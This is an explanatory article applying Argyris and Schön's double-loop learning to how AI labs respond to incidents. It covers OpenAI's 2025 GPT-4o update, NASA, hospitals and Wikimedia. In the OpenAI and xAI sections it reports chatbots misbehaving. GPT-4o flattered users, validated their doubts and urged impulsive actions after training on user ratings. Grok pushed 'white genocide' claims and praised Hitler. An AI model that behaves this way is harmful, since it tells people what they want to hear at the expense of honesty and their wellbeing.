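# Double-loop learning and how AI labs respond to incidents

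## Argyris and Schön's two kinds of learning

Double-loop learning is a concept from the study of organizations that Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed in the 1970s. They distinguished two ways of responding to an error. A company whose results fall short can change what it does but keep its goals, which they called single-loop learning. It can also question the goals and assumptions behind its actions and change those first, which they called double-loop learning. A company that builds AI systems is doing single-loop learning if it only patches a model that misbehaved, and double-loop learning if it also reconsiders the target or the test that let the misbehavior through.

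Argyris (1923–2013) trained as a psychologist and taught at Yale and then at Harvard. According to *Chris Argyris*, an article in the online encyclopedia infed, he first studied how formal structures and control systems affect the people who work under them, and then how senior executives behave. Schön (1930–1997) trained as a philosopher and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their first joint book, *Theory in Practice* (1974), was about how individual professionals decide what to do and why they so often act on principles other than the ones they profess. In 1977 Argyris presented the idea to managers in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Double Loop Learning in Organizations," which featured a company that kept making a product for years after some employees knew it was failing.

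In their second joint book, *Organizational Learning* (1978), Argyris and Schön extended the theory to organizations, asking what it would mean for an organization to learn, over and above its members. They built the argument from four cases, including a food technology firm and a university, according to psychsafety.com's summary of the book. They defined learning as the detection and correction of error. It is single-loop when the correction lets the organization carry on with its present policies and objectives, and double-loop when the correction changes the norms, policies and objectives themselves.

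### From a mismatch to a correction

Argyris and Schön hold that people act on theories of their own, mostly without noticing. Such a theory has the form "in situation S, to bring about consequence C, do A." In *Organizational Learning II*, their restatement of the subject, Argyris and Schön (1996) add two elements to the formula: the values that make C worth having, and the assumptions that make it plausible that A will produce C. Governing variables are the goals, norms and assumptions that people's actions have to satisfy, and they determine what counts as an error. Action strategies are the moves people make to satisfy these variables, and consequences are whatever follows, intended or not.

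In an example from the same book, a telephone company's network suddenly breaks down. The company wants a reliable network (a governing variable), writes and tests software to get one (an action strategy), and gets an outage (a consequence). Argyris and Schön define an error as a mismatch between what people expected and what happened, so the outage is an error even before anyone knows whose mistake caused it. The staff trace it to a fault buried in millions of lines of code.

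The staff can then correct the problem in two ways. They can improve how they test software, which may be enough and leaves the company's objectives unchanged. But they might investigate further and find that their own efforts to improve the network's performance have been making the software more complex and therefore more fragile. Two of the company's objectives then conflict, and better testing will not resolve the conflict. Somebody has to decide how much performance the company will give up for reliability. The first kind of correction uses a single loop from the result back to the actions. The second adds a loop from the result back to the governing variables, and the actions then change as well.

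The loops come from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Argyris and Schön borrowed the distinction from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whose examples included heating and cooling systems, and the thermostat has been the standard example since. A thermostat set to 68 degrees corrects the error when the room gets too cold by turning on the heat, but it doesn't change the setting. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, a reprint of a 1977 article, Argyris (1982) describes double-loop learning as the equivalent of the thermostat questioning its orders.

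The thermostat comparison explains the logic but leaves out most of the difficulty, because a thermostat has no interests to protect. In a firm, somebody chose the objective, defended it in meetings and perhaps earned a promotion for it. Argyris comes close to making this point in the same article, where he writes that errors become much harder to identify and correct when the objectives themselves need reexamination, or when some person or department is going to get in trouble.

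An organization also differs from a thermostat in having many norms instead of one setting, and these norms can conflict. Argyris and Schön give the example of a chemical firm that sets up a research division because it wants growth. The division invents things the firm does not know how to sell. The firm makes intermediate materials, and to exploit the new technologies it would have to move into consumer products, which have shorter lives and need unfamiliar marketing. Growth then conflicts with another norm, predictable management, which the managers may never have put into words. Making the research division more efficient makes this conflict worse.

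Whether the firm learns depends on what the managers do next. If the chief executive sides with the researchers and overrules the old guard, the firm's priorities may well shift, but Argyris and Schön don't call this learning, because nobody understands the conflict any better. If the managers find a line of research that suits the existing business, they have found a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem, which is a perfectly good outcome. They do double-loop learning when they weigh growth against predictability, or ask why they hold these standards, and revise the norms as a result. A changed goal therefore counts as double-loop learning only if it comes out of an inquiry into the error.

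### What an organization professes and what it does

The thermostat analogy also misleads because anyone can read a thermostat's setting off its dial. An organization's policy statements, organization charts and job descriptions appear to show the norms it follows, but they may be wrong.

Argyris and Schön distinguish people's espoused theory, the account they give of why they act as they do, from their theory-in-use, the goals and assumptions that an observer can infer from what they do. The two often differ, usually for reasons other than lying. Some people cannot describe the know-how they act on. Others could, but the subject is off limits because talking about the gap would embarrass or threaten someone.

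*The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (Argyris, 1982) reports a seminar exercise that shows the gap. Fifteen top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation read what a senior executive, Y, had said to an older colleague, X, whose performance had slipped. They found Y blunt and insensitive, and thought X would turn defensive and learn nothing. Argyris then had them write out the conversation in which they would tell Y this. Five told Y directly that he had handled it badly, much as Y had told X. The other ten used questions to steer him toward that verdict without telling him why they were asking. Both groups controlled the conversation and never tested their judgment of Y, although they had advised Y not to treat X this way. When the inconsistency came up in discussion, their first reaction was disbelief.

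Argyris got the same result with 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people in all. However, the conversations were imaginary, and he and his associates did most of the research on these patterns, as the infed article points out. Argyris told readers who tried the exercise not to worry about how accurately they remembered or planned a conversation, because if his theory was correct, they could not write anything inconsistent with their theory-in-use. This assumes much of what the exercise should establish. The weaker conclusion, that capable people regularly break their own advice without noticing, seems safe enough.

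Argyris and Schön judge an organization by its theory-in-use because that is what will produce its behavior the next time. Managers can rewrite a policy statement without changing what anyone does. In *Organizational Learning II* they ask what makes the United States Army the same army after fifty years, when its soldiers, uniforms and weapons have all changed. Their answer is whatever has stayed constant in the way it commands, trains and promotes people. An outsider can reconstruct a theory-in-use only from patterns of conduct, and the same conduct may fit several reconstructions. Argyris and Schön treat each reconstruction as a hypothesis to test against further observation.

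### How a person's lesson becomes the organization's

When Argyris and Schön first proposed in the early 1970s that organizations learn, some distinguished social scientists found the idea repellent because they believed only individuals could learn. Argyris and Schön answered by first explaining how an organization differs from a crowd. Students gathered outside a dean's office become an organization once they have agreed on a way to make decisions in the group's name, given certain people authority to act for it, and drawn a line between members and everyone else, even if they write none of this down. A member can then look into a problem on the organization's behalf. The organization has learned when that inquiry changes its theory-in-use and the result becomes part of the files, protocols and guidelines its members work from, or of their shared understanding of how the organization operates.

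People in an organization can learn something without the organization itself learning it. Employees may see that their market is changing but not act on it. A small group may act on an idea without the organization's knowledge. The first prototype of the Sidewinder missile, for example, came out of a secret, unauthorized project in a shed at a naval research station, and it became the organization's achievement only after others discovered the project and the organization formally adopted it. A lesson may also be lost when the few people who know it leave. Even when staff stay, the organization may not use what they know. Social workers may know that a category such as "dysfunctional families" misses most of what matters about their clients, while their agency continues to sort clients by it.

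An organization can also learn about how it learns. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called learning how to learn deutero-learning, and Schön's *Deutero-learning in organizations* (1975) applied the term to organizations. Suppose a chief executive finds that every innovation in the company needs 275 sign-offs. Reducing the number would correct what Argyris and Schön call a first-order error. The chief executive could also ask how long people had known about the requirement and what prevented them from questioning it. Those questions address a second-order error, the failure of inquiry that allowed the first error to persist. If the answers lead the company to change its incentives, its channels for raising problems, or what people feel free to say in meetings, it also becomes better at finding future errors.

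### When one loop is enough

Most errors call for single-loop correction, so double-loop learning is not inherently better. When an inspector finds a defective part, for example, the engineers change the production method and keep the quality standard, which was never at fault. Reconsidering the standard after every defective part would greatly slow production. Argyris thought that the overwhelming majority of learning in organizations is single-loop, since its purpose is to get the job done within stated policy.

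Double-loop learning can involve less change than single-loop learning. A firm that revised the quality norm for one product would be doing double-loop learning, even if it left nearly everything else alone. Rebuilding a whole plant to meet a target that nobody has questioned would still be single-loop learning.

Double-loop learning can replace a goal with a worse one. Someone who asks why the thermostat is set to 68 might decide on 40 and end up with frozen pipes. Argyris and Schön say that changed values may be undesirable, and that one can find out only by examining the particular change and the inquiry that led to it. Their case for double-loop learning is narrower than its popularity suggests. Single-loop learning makes an organization more effective at pursuing its existing goals, but an organization cannot use it to judge whether those goals are worth pursuing. Their example is Adolf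 Eichmann's bureaucracy, which learned over time to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently.

### The trouble with observing it

The most common complaint about double-loop learning is that people cite it far more than they use it. In *Revitalizing double-loop learning in organizational contexts*, Caceres Auqui and Furlan (2023) reviewed 128 studies published between 1974 and 2021 and concluded that the concept has had only a superficial influence on research and practice. They attribute this to its complicated definition and the difficulty of applying it. They treat measurement as a separate problem, and they object to a growing number of empirical studies that use the term but ignore what Argyris and Schön meant by it.

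Caceres Auqui and Furlan count assumptions among the governing variables, so questioning and changing one is double-loop learning. *Organizational Learning II* calls it single-loop learning when a firm changes the assumptions underlying its strategies but keeps its values. One can reconcile the two by distinguishing assumptions about means from assumptions about what counts as failure. "Better testing tools will keep the network reliable" is a belief about means, and a company that drops it has changed its strategy. "A network that passes its tests is reliable" determines what the company will recognize as a failure, so giving it up effectively changes a goal.

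Measurement is harder because governing variables cannot be observed directly. An observer has to infer them from conduct before and after the error, then show that any change came from inquiry rather than from a power struggle or market conditions. Two careful observers could disagree at any of these steps.

Blackman, Connelly and Henderson (2004), in *Does double loop learning create reliable knowledge?*, raise a different concern, which would remain even if double-loop learning were easy to measure. They use the philosopher Karl Popper's work to examine how individual experience turns into organizational knowledge, and they argue that double-loop learning may frequently create mistakes and overlook promising lines of thought. People can sincerely question an assumption and replace it with a false one. They think individuals can protect against this by taking on more of the burden of justifying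 what they claim to know than advice about learning organizations usually asks of them. If they are right, evidence that double-loop learning took place does not show that the organization is better informed.

Argyris and Schön could accept most of that, since they never promised that revised values would be good or that the lessons people draw would be true. Their reply on vagueness is a decent one: they concede that organizational learning has fuzzy edges, but argue that borderline cases don't damage a definition as long as many examples clearly fit it and one can say what information would settle the others. For double-loop learning, one can specify that information fairly exactly. It is which goal people acted on before the error, which goal they act on now, and what inquiry led them from one to the other. A rough test, when a company announces new priorities, is to find a later decision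 where the old and new priorities would have led to different choices, and see which choice the company made.

The reply is less helpful for measurement. Much of the information that would settle a case is in meetings and memos that outsiders never see, and it may be years before an organization faces a decision where its old and new priorities would lead to different choices. Until then, outsiders can only judge provisionally whether it has changed its goals or just its description of them.

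## Telling a patch from a change of assumptions in an AI lab

After an incident (an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its intended limits in a way that could have), a lab can change many different things. A lab whose chatbot flatters its users could make any of these changes, from the narrowest to the widest:

| What the lab changes | What that could mean for a flattering chatbot |
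|---|---|
| Output filter or system prompt | Block certain replies, or add "do not flatter" to the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation |
| Training | Train the model on more examples of candid answers |
| Reward | Give the model less credit for replies that users like and more for accurate ones |
| Tests and launch criteria | Measure flattery before release, and hold back a model that flatters too much |
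| Pace of development | Leave more time between updates, so that testers can look into their doubts |
| Commercial goal | Stop treating it as a success when people use the chatbot more |

Argyris and Schön never drew up such a list, and a change's place on it doesn't determine which kind of learning took place. A lab can postpone a release for a month to fix a bug without changing any of its goals. It can also rewrite one line of its launch criteria, the conditions a model must meet before release, and thereby reverse which of two considerations takes priority when they conflict.

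The reward is the easiest item to misjudge. In reinforcement learning, a lab trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, so a new reward changes the model's goal. The lab's own goal may stay the same, because the reward is a means to it. Someone who turns a thermostat from 68 to 70 because the room still feels cold has changed the setting but still has the goal of being comfortable. Similarly, a lab may rewrite a reward because the old one failed to produce the popular product it wanted, and still want the same product.

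Launch criteria are closer to the lab's goals because they determine what the lab treats as a failure. But if a bad result on a new test can't stop a release, the test only gives the lab more information.

### A test in five steps

Argyris and Schön's theory suggests a way to examine a lab's response:

1. Name the error. What did the lab expect, and what happened instead?
2. Name the governing variable that made the faulty system look acceptable.
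3. Ask whether the lab changed that variable, and whether it did so because of what it learned about the error.
4. Ask whether practice followed the announcement when the old variable and the new one conflicted.
5. Ask whether the change lasted, especially once it began to cost the lab something.

Observers will disagree most about the second step. An incident often has more than one plausible governing variable, and a lab may have changed one and kept another, so it makes sense to take each candidate through the remaining steps separately. Sometimes there is no deeper problem to find, as when a filter failed to load and the lab should simply fix it.

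### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published on May 2.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight it gives each signal shapes how the model behaves. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

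The update then did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

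The doubts came from people who had spent time talking with the model. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the update felt wrong to the team because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and too lavish with praise. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. The company had to choose between favorable numbers and some testers' impressions. It released the update because users had liked it, a decision it called "the wrong call" in its post-mortem.

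Users complained immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a single-loop correction, since satisfaction remains the target and OpenAI only measures it over a longer period. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found this explanation thin but welcomed the May 2 post-mortem, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

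The post-mortem went further than the first explanation. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to try some updates early with volunteers.

OpenAI did not use Argyris and Schön's terms, so classifying its response takes some interpretation. The error is fairly clear. OpenAI expected a more helpful personality and got a model that told people what they wanted to hear. At least two governing variables could explain it. One is the assumption that a model is ready for release if users in a trial prefer it, whatever the testers think. Another is the goal of getting people to return to ChatGPT more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned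 daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

OpenAI announced a change to the first variable. It had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and had rarely used them to decide whether a model could launch. Under the new criteria, doubts like those raised in April could stop a release that users liked. The change revised what OpenAI would count as a failed model and came out of an inquiry into the error, so as announced it was double-loop learning. OpenAI did not examine the second variable in that inquiry. Its post-mortem listed usage patterns among the things that A/B tests measure, but OpenAI did not ask there whether more usage was a good goal.

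### From the announcement to late 2026

OpenAI was slow to change its practice. The version it restored in April was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

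This is decent evidence that OpenAI improved the product, but weaker evidence about its launch criteria, since a lab can train a better model without giving its testers more say. If OpenAI held back a model because its testers didn't like it, even though users did, that would be stronger evidence that the criteria had changed, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

In October 2025, OpenAI faced something closer to a choice between its old priorities and its new ones. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems.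 Customers could now choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. In 2021, it had barred developers from using its models for adult content after employees raised concerns about people becoming dependent on a companion app built on its technology.

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red," and Newsday reported that he wanted faster, more reliable and more personalized answers. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* adds that he paused advertising plans and that Turley described the team as focused on growing ChatGPT. OpenAI was evidently willing to postpone revenue to improve and expand the product. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, attributes the retirement of several GPT-4o variants in February 2026 to their sycophancy. But companies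 retire old models for many reasons, and retiring one does not change the goal for the next one.

None of this breaks the promise of May 2025, since a company can try to gain users while refusing to flatter them. But it suggests that the episode did not change OpenAI's goal of growth. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement," and its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

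The April update is a counterexample to that reasoning, because users were more likely to return to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw. A higher return rate therefore cannot by itself distinguish a useful model from a flattering one. In a study by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. To base decisions on "healthy engagement", OpenAI would need to measure health separately from engagement.

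In 2026 state governments took legal action over ChatGPT's sycophancy. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep conversations going by agreeing with people, because longer conversations produce more data and make users more likely to buy subscriptions, ArcaMax reported. Eleven days later, 42 states demanded records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). Eight states sued on October 14. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They also accuse the company of undermining safety in pursuit of profit.

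OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," that no system is perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. This defends how OpenAI limits harm but doesn't address what it wants the product to achieve. The states have not yet proved their allegations. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that all the incidents they cite may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The records the 42 states demanded could be more informative than either side's statements, particularly if they show how OpenAI weighed return rates against testers' objections in later launches.

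On the public evidence, OpenAI revised its standard for releasing a model but kept the goal of getting people to use ChatGPT more. Whether that is a shortcoming depends on what caused the error. Nearly every consumer company wants to grow, and if the fault lay only in how OpenAI judged its updates, the changes of May 2025 were enough. But if the pressure to grow made the favorable user data so persuasive, the same pressure will affect how OpenAI applies the new criteria.

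### Grok and the accumulation of prohibitions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stayed closer to the narrow end of the range in 2025. In May its chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. It published its prompts, tightened the review of changes to them and set up a monitoring team. In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI attributed this to old instructions that an update had brought back, including one about not being afraid to offend people, and removed them.

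The tighter review was more than a patch, but it controlled who could edit Grok's instructions without addressing their purpose. A plausible governing variable in the July case is xAI's wish for a chatbot more willing to offend than its competitors, and xAI's explanation did not reconsider that wish. The blogger varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, describes Grok's episodes as separate dials, which fits the July fix, where xAI turned one of them back down. OpenAI, by contrast, at least announced a change in who could stop a launch and on what grounds.

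Li and Zhao (2026) describe a general form of this habit in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. They argue that organizations often store what they learn from a failure as one more prohibition, guardrail or requirement to send such cases to a human. These additions pile up, and nobody finds out where the original rule stops working. Li and Zhao cite Argyris and Schön's distinction between the two loops.

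Suppose a company instructs its customer-service AI to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer only wants to know the amount of a refund, and repeated empathy makes them angrier. The company could conclude that empathy was wrong and restrict it, but then the AI would learn only what to avoid. Li and Zhao would have the company conclude that the AI misjudged what kind of help the customer needed, so that the AI learns what to check before it decides how to respond.

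Their test is whether the variables an organization already uses can explain the failure. If they can, the organization needs to adjust a threshold or a condition. If they cannot, a variable is missing. Li and Zhao express part of this with sets. V(IS) contains the variables in the statement of when a rule works, and V(BUT) contains those in the description of a case where it failed. The failure may hold new information if

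V(BUT) \ V(IS) ≠ ∅,

that is, if its description includes at least one variable that the rule left out. Anyone can add irrelevant details to a description, so they also require the new variable to help explain why the rule worked in one case and failed in the other.

Li and Zhao write about organizations that use AI and offer their method as a proposal for others to test, but it carries over rather well to OpenAI's case. The April update had scored well on intelligence, on safety and with users, so stricter thresholds on those measures would probably not have caught the problem. The missing variable was whether the model agreed with people when it shouldn't, and OpenAI set out to add it. But adding a variable doesn't necessarily change the goal. A lab could measure sycophancy carefully and still release a sycophantic model because it brought more users back. Li and Zhao's test can expose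 a patch that is too narrow, but an observer still has to find out which considerations the lab puts first when they conflict.

### What researchers have counted

A few well-documented cases cannot show how often companies go beyond a first fix. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 incidents submitted before December 2024 to AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. They developed categories of response from 200 incidents that had led to some concrete action, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to classify all 1,060. The most common response was a public statement by the party responsible, found in 541 incidents (51%). Changes to an AI system's design or development were found in 112 (10.57%), and companies made nearly all of them.

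Changes to law or policy appeared in 79 incidents (7.45%). Governments and regulators made such changes in 54 of them and AI companies in 29, with some overlap. In 47 incidents (4.43%), someone discontinued a product or feature.

The categories of design change and policy change do not correspond to single-loop and double-loop learning. The policy changes include TikTok's addition of a Dutch version of its privacy policy, which involved no apparent change in goals. A design change might follow from a revised goal or might only be a repair. The collection also covers police forces, airlines and employers that use AI, so its percentages do not describe AI labs in particular.

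When Xiao and colleagues checked the model's coding against human coders on 200 incidents, it got the type of action right 87% of the time. Errors at that rate could considerably change the total for a response that occurs in about a tenth of cases. They also warn that a repository built mainly from news reports overrepresents prominent cases and misses changes that companies don't disclose. The true share of incidents that led to internal reform could therefore be higher than their figures suggest.

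Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, started from a larger set of 9,705 news articles from three incident databases. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions that people took in response to the incidents. They found such actions in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels of 32 kinds. Their work extended a taxonomy of mitigations that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. About 40% of the labels belonged to kinds of response missing from that taxonomy.

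They grouped most of these under four new headings: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and "Avoidance & Denial." The last covers organizations that reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred, instead of changing anything. This heading is useful because a taxonomy built only from recommended measures would leave such responses out. One article could receive up to five labels, and several articles may cover the same event, so the totals don't show how many incidents occurred. The taxonomy also has no heading for companies that changed their objectives, so an observer would have to look for such changes under headings like risk management or model alignment.

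Better reporting could narrow the gap. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that databases and regulators define incidents differently, with some including near misses and others requiring actual harm. They also found no standard rules for what companies should monitor and report. They argue that to explain an incident, investigators need records of the organization as well as the system, including design decisions, assumptions about risk, and who approved what. The five steps call for largely the same records. The European Commission's draft reporting template starts with what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive root causes to a later report.

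## Why organizations stop at the first correction, and what outside inquiry adds

An investigator with the right records can still miss the governing variable behind an incident if the people who know about it won't talk. Argyris thought such silence was normal. He and Schön traced it to a set of values they called Model I, which they believed almost everyone acts on when a situation becomes embarrassing or threatening. People following Model I try to stay in control, win, suppress negative feelings and appear rational. The purpose of all four values is to avoid feeling vulnerable or incompetent, according to *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (Argyris, 1991).

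Suppose an engineer believes that a product her director championed has a basic flaw. If she says so, she will embarrass the director and may lose the argument. She waits until she has a solution to offer, then describes the flaw as something the team is handling, so the director hears nothing alarming. They also avoid discussing why nobody spoke up, because an honest answer would embarrass them both. Argyris called such habits defensive routines. They are hard to get rid of because people cover up the routine as well as the error. Argyris and Schön add in *What Is an Organization That It May Learn?* that people who have spent years learning to live with these habits can become attached to them, and even exclaim "don't make waves!"

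The company in Argyris's 1977 article lost more than $100 million on what he calls Product X. When top management dropped it, at least five employees had known for six years that it was a failure. Three were plant managers who dealt with the production problems every day. The other two worked in marketing and realized that solving those problems would make the product too expensive to sell.

At first these employees hoped that hard work would save Product X. Then they wrote memos, which they worded carefully because top management was praising the product and disliked bad news without a solution. Middle managers found the memos too blunt. Their own studies had justified making Product X, so they wanted time to check the gloomy predictions. Once convinced, they passed the news up a little at a time, shortening the memos for executives who liked to read a single page. Top management learned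 that there was a problem but not how bad it was, and kept praising the product.

Nobody in this story had to lie, and most of the delays had a respectable reason. Dropping Product X corrected the mistake of making it, but didn't change the norm that bad news must come with a solution, which could delay the next warning just as long. Argyris tells the story with hindsight, though. Large companies probably always have a few people who think a given product will fail, and he doesn't tell us about the ones who were wrong.

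### Why success makes it worse

Argyris spent 15 years studying management consultants, most of them from leading business schools, and concluded that highly educated people are often the worst at double-loop learning. They have rarely failed, so they have had little practice at learning from failure, and they become defensive when they do fail.

In one of Chris Argyris's cases, a manager wanted his team to review a project that had satisfied the client but could have gone better. He brought in an outside consultant whom the team trusted, had the meeting recorded, and invited criticism of himself. The team spent about three hours on his mistakes. When he then asked about theirs, they blamed the client and their managers, and their best suggestion for improving their own work was to "promise less."

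The case is useful because the manager had removed several of the usual excuses. The team had time, a direct invitation and firsthand knowledge of the project. But the manager was still their boss, so they had good reason not to list their failings in front of him. Argyris also doesn't compare the consultants with less successful employees, so his cases are better evidence that successful people can learn badly from failure than that they learn worst.

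Argyris's remedy was Model II, a different set of values: valid information, free and informed choice, and commitment to the choice made. People using it state their views and the evidence for them, and invite others to prove them wrong. One chief executive, whose four department heads kept fighting, wrote out a conversation he planned to have with them and, in a second column, the thoughts he would keep to himself. He then showed them both columns. Many of his private judgments turned out to be wrong, and the department heads had already noticed much of what he thought he was hiding. Argyris insisted that senior managers change first, because otherwise they would disown any change that came from below.

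Most of the evidence for Model II comes from Argyris's own work with clients, which he interprets in the same circular way as his seminar exercise, so studies by other people are a better test. When consultants at another firm objected to the unflattering rules he thought explained their behavior, he wrote that their objections almost always confirmed the rules.

### Evidence from hospitals, NASA and Wikimedia

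Tucker and Edmondson, in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. Most of the failures they saw were small obstacles, such as missing supplies or information. A nurse who ran out of clean linen would take some from another unit and go back to her patients. Nurses also did something about the cause, such as telling the people responsible, in fewer than a tenth of cases. Even fixing the linen delivery schedule would be single-loop learning, and the hospitals usually didn't get that far.

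Defensiveness explains only part of why organizations stop at the first correction. Tucker and Edmondson attribute much of it to qualities that hospitals admire. Nurses took pride in coping by themselves, hospitals ran their units with little slack, and managers had stepped back from daily work in the name of empowerment. Each workaround helped a patient that day but hid the problem from anyone who could have solved it permanently.

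NASA had far more time to think. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had argued against launching. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely. Each safe return made the next approval easier, as *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains. Eventually the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

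After the *Challenger* accident, NASA redesigned the faulty joint, and it held. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. Shuttles had been shedding foam for years without disaster, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had returned to practices from the time of *Challenger*, including too little concern about unexpected results, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after the first accident, but its safety staff still depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

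In Argyris and Schön's terms, NASA corrected the part but kept the governing variable, an assumption that a known flaw is acceptable if it hasn't yet destroyed a shuttle. This is an interpretation of the board's findings, since the board used its own terms, but few cases fit the theory so well. The case also raises doubts about outside inquiry, because a presidential commission had already investigated NASA after *Challenger*.

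The best numbers on what happens to planned fixes come from Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, which publishes its incident reports. Pope and Sillito (2026) followed up 477 reports from 2015 to 2024 and compared 810 of the resulting tasks with 492 other tasks:

| | Tasks after an incident | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 73% | 62% |
| Abandoned, including duplicates | 11% | 20% |
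| Median time open | 68 days | 29 days |
| Slowest quarter open for at least | 447 days | 133 days |

Wikimedia's engineers gave these tasks higher priority than other work and completed a larger share of them, although much of the difference in completion arose because more of the other tasks were duplicates or invalid. Yet these tasks took more than twice as long as the others. To find out why, Pope and Sillito read the discussions of 33 tasks, many of them unusually slow for their priority. Some problems were so complex that engineers had to keep investigating before they knew what to change. Other work also competed for their time, and in several cases they forgot a task, sometimes because it had no clear owner.

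Fifty-four percent of the code changes that followed incidents were made in a single repository of server settings, where the typical change affected six lines. This looks like single-loop learning, though code alone can't show whether the engineers also reconsidered their goals. The study is weak evidence against Argyris, because people seldom display defensive routines in public comments, and an organization that publishes its failures is probably less defensive than most. But it shows that fixes can stall for months without anyone hiding anything.

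In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, an earlier study of 13 incident reports from companies such as GitHub and Slack, Sillito and Pope (2024) found 50 stated lessons, 29 of which came with a planned action. They began the research after a lunch in 2018 at which a software team discussed a failure that had affected millions of users. The team's report included the lesson "configuration is code," meaning that changing a setting can do as much damage as changing a program. The engineers had fixed specific faults, but they were frustrated that configuration changes kept causing incidents, and it wasn't clear that the organization had learned the lesson. They were discussing the problem openly, so it probably wasn't taboo.

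### Telling defensiveness from plainer causes

Barkett and colleagues argue that organizations can drift into disaster without negligence or malice. They emphasize production pressure and structural secrecy, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of *Challenger* for how the ordinary division of labor keeps safety information from the people who need it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) similarly note that some people in NASA's scattered teams and contractors knew about the danger to the seals. They also list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster, so they treat defensiveness and structure as compatible explanations.

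Success is another reason organizations stop at the first correction. Argyris and Schön borrow organization theorist James March's term "competence trap" for a company that keeps doing what once worked after conditions have changed. Its managers may have nothing to hide, but they are drawing the wrong conclusion from a good record.

The right remedy depends on the cause. More staff would help nurses who have no time to report a problem, and assigning a clear owner would help with a forgotten task. Neither would have helped Argyris's consultants much. If people have the time, the information and a safe way to speak but still avoid one subject, defensiveness becomes the more likely explanation.

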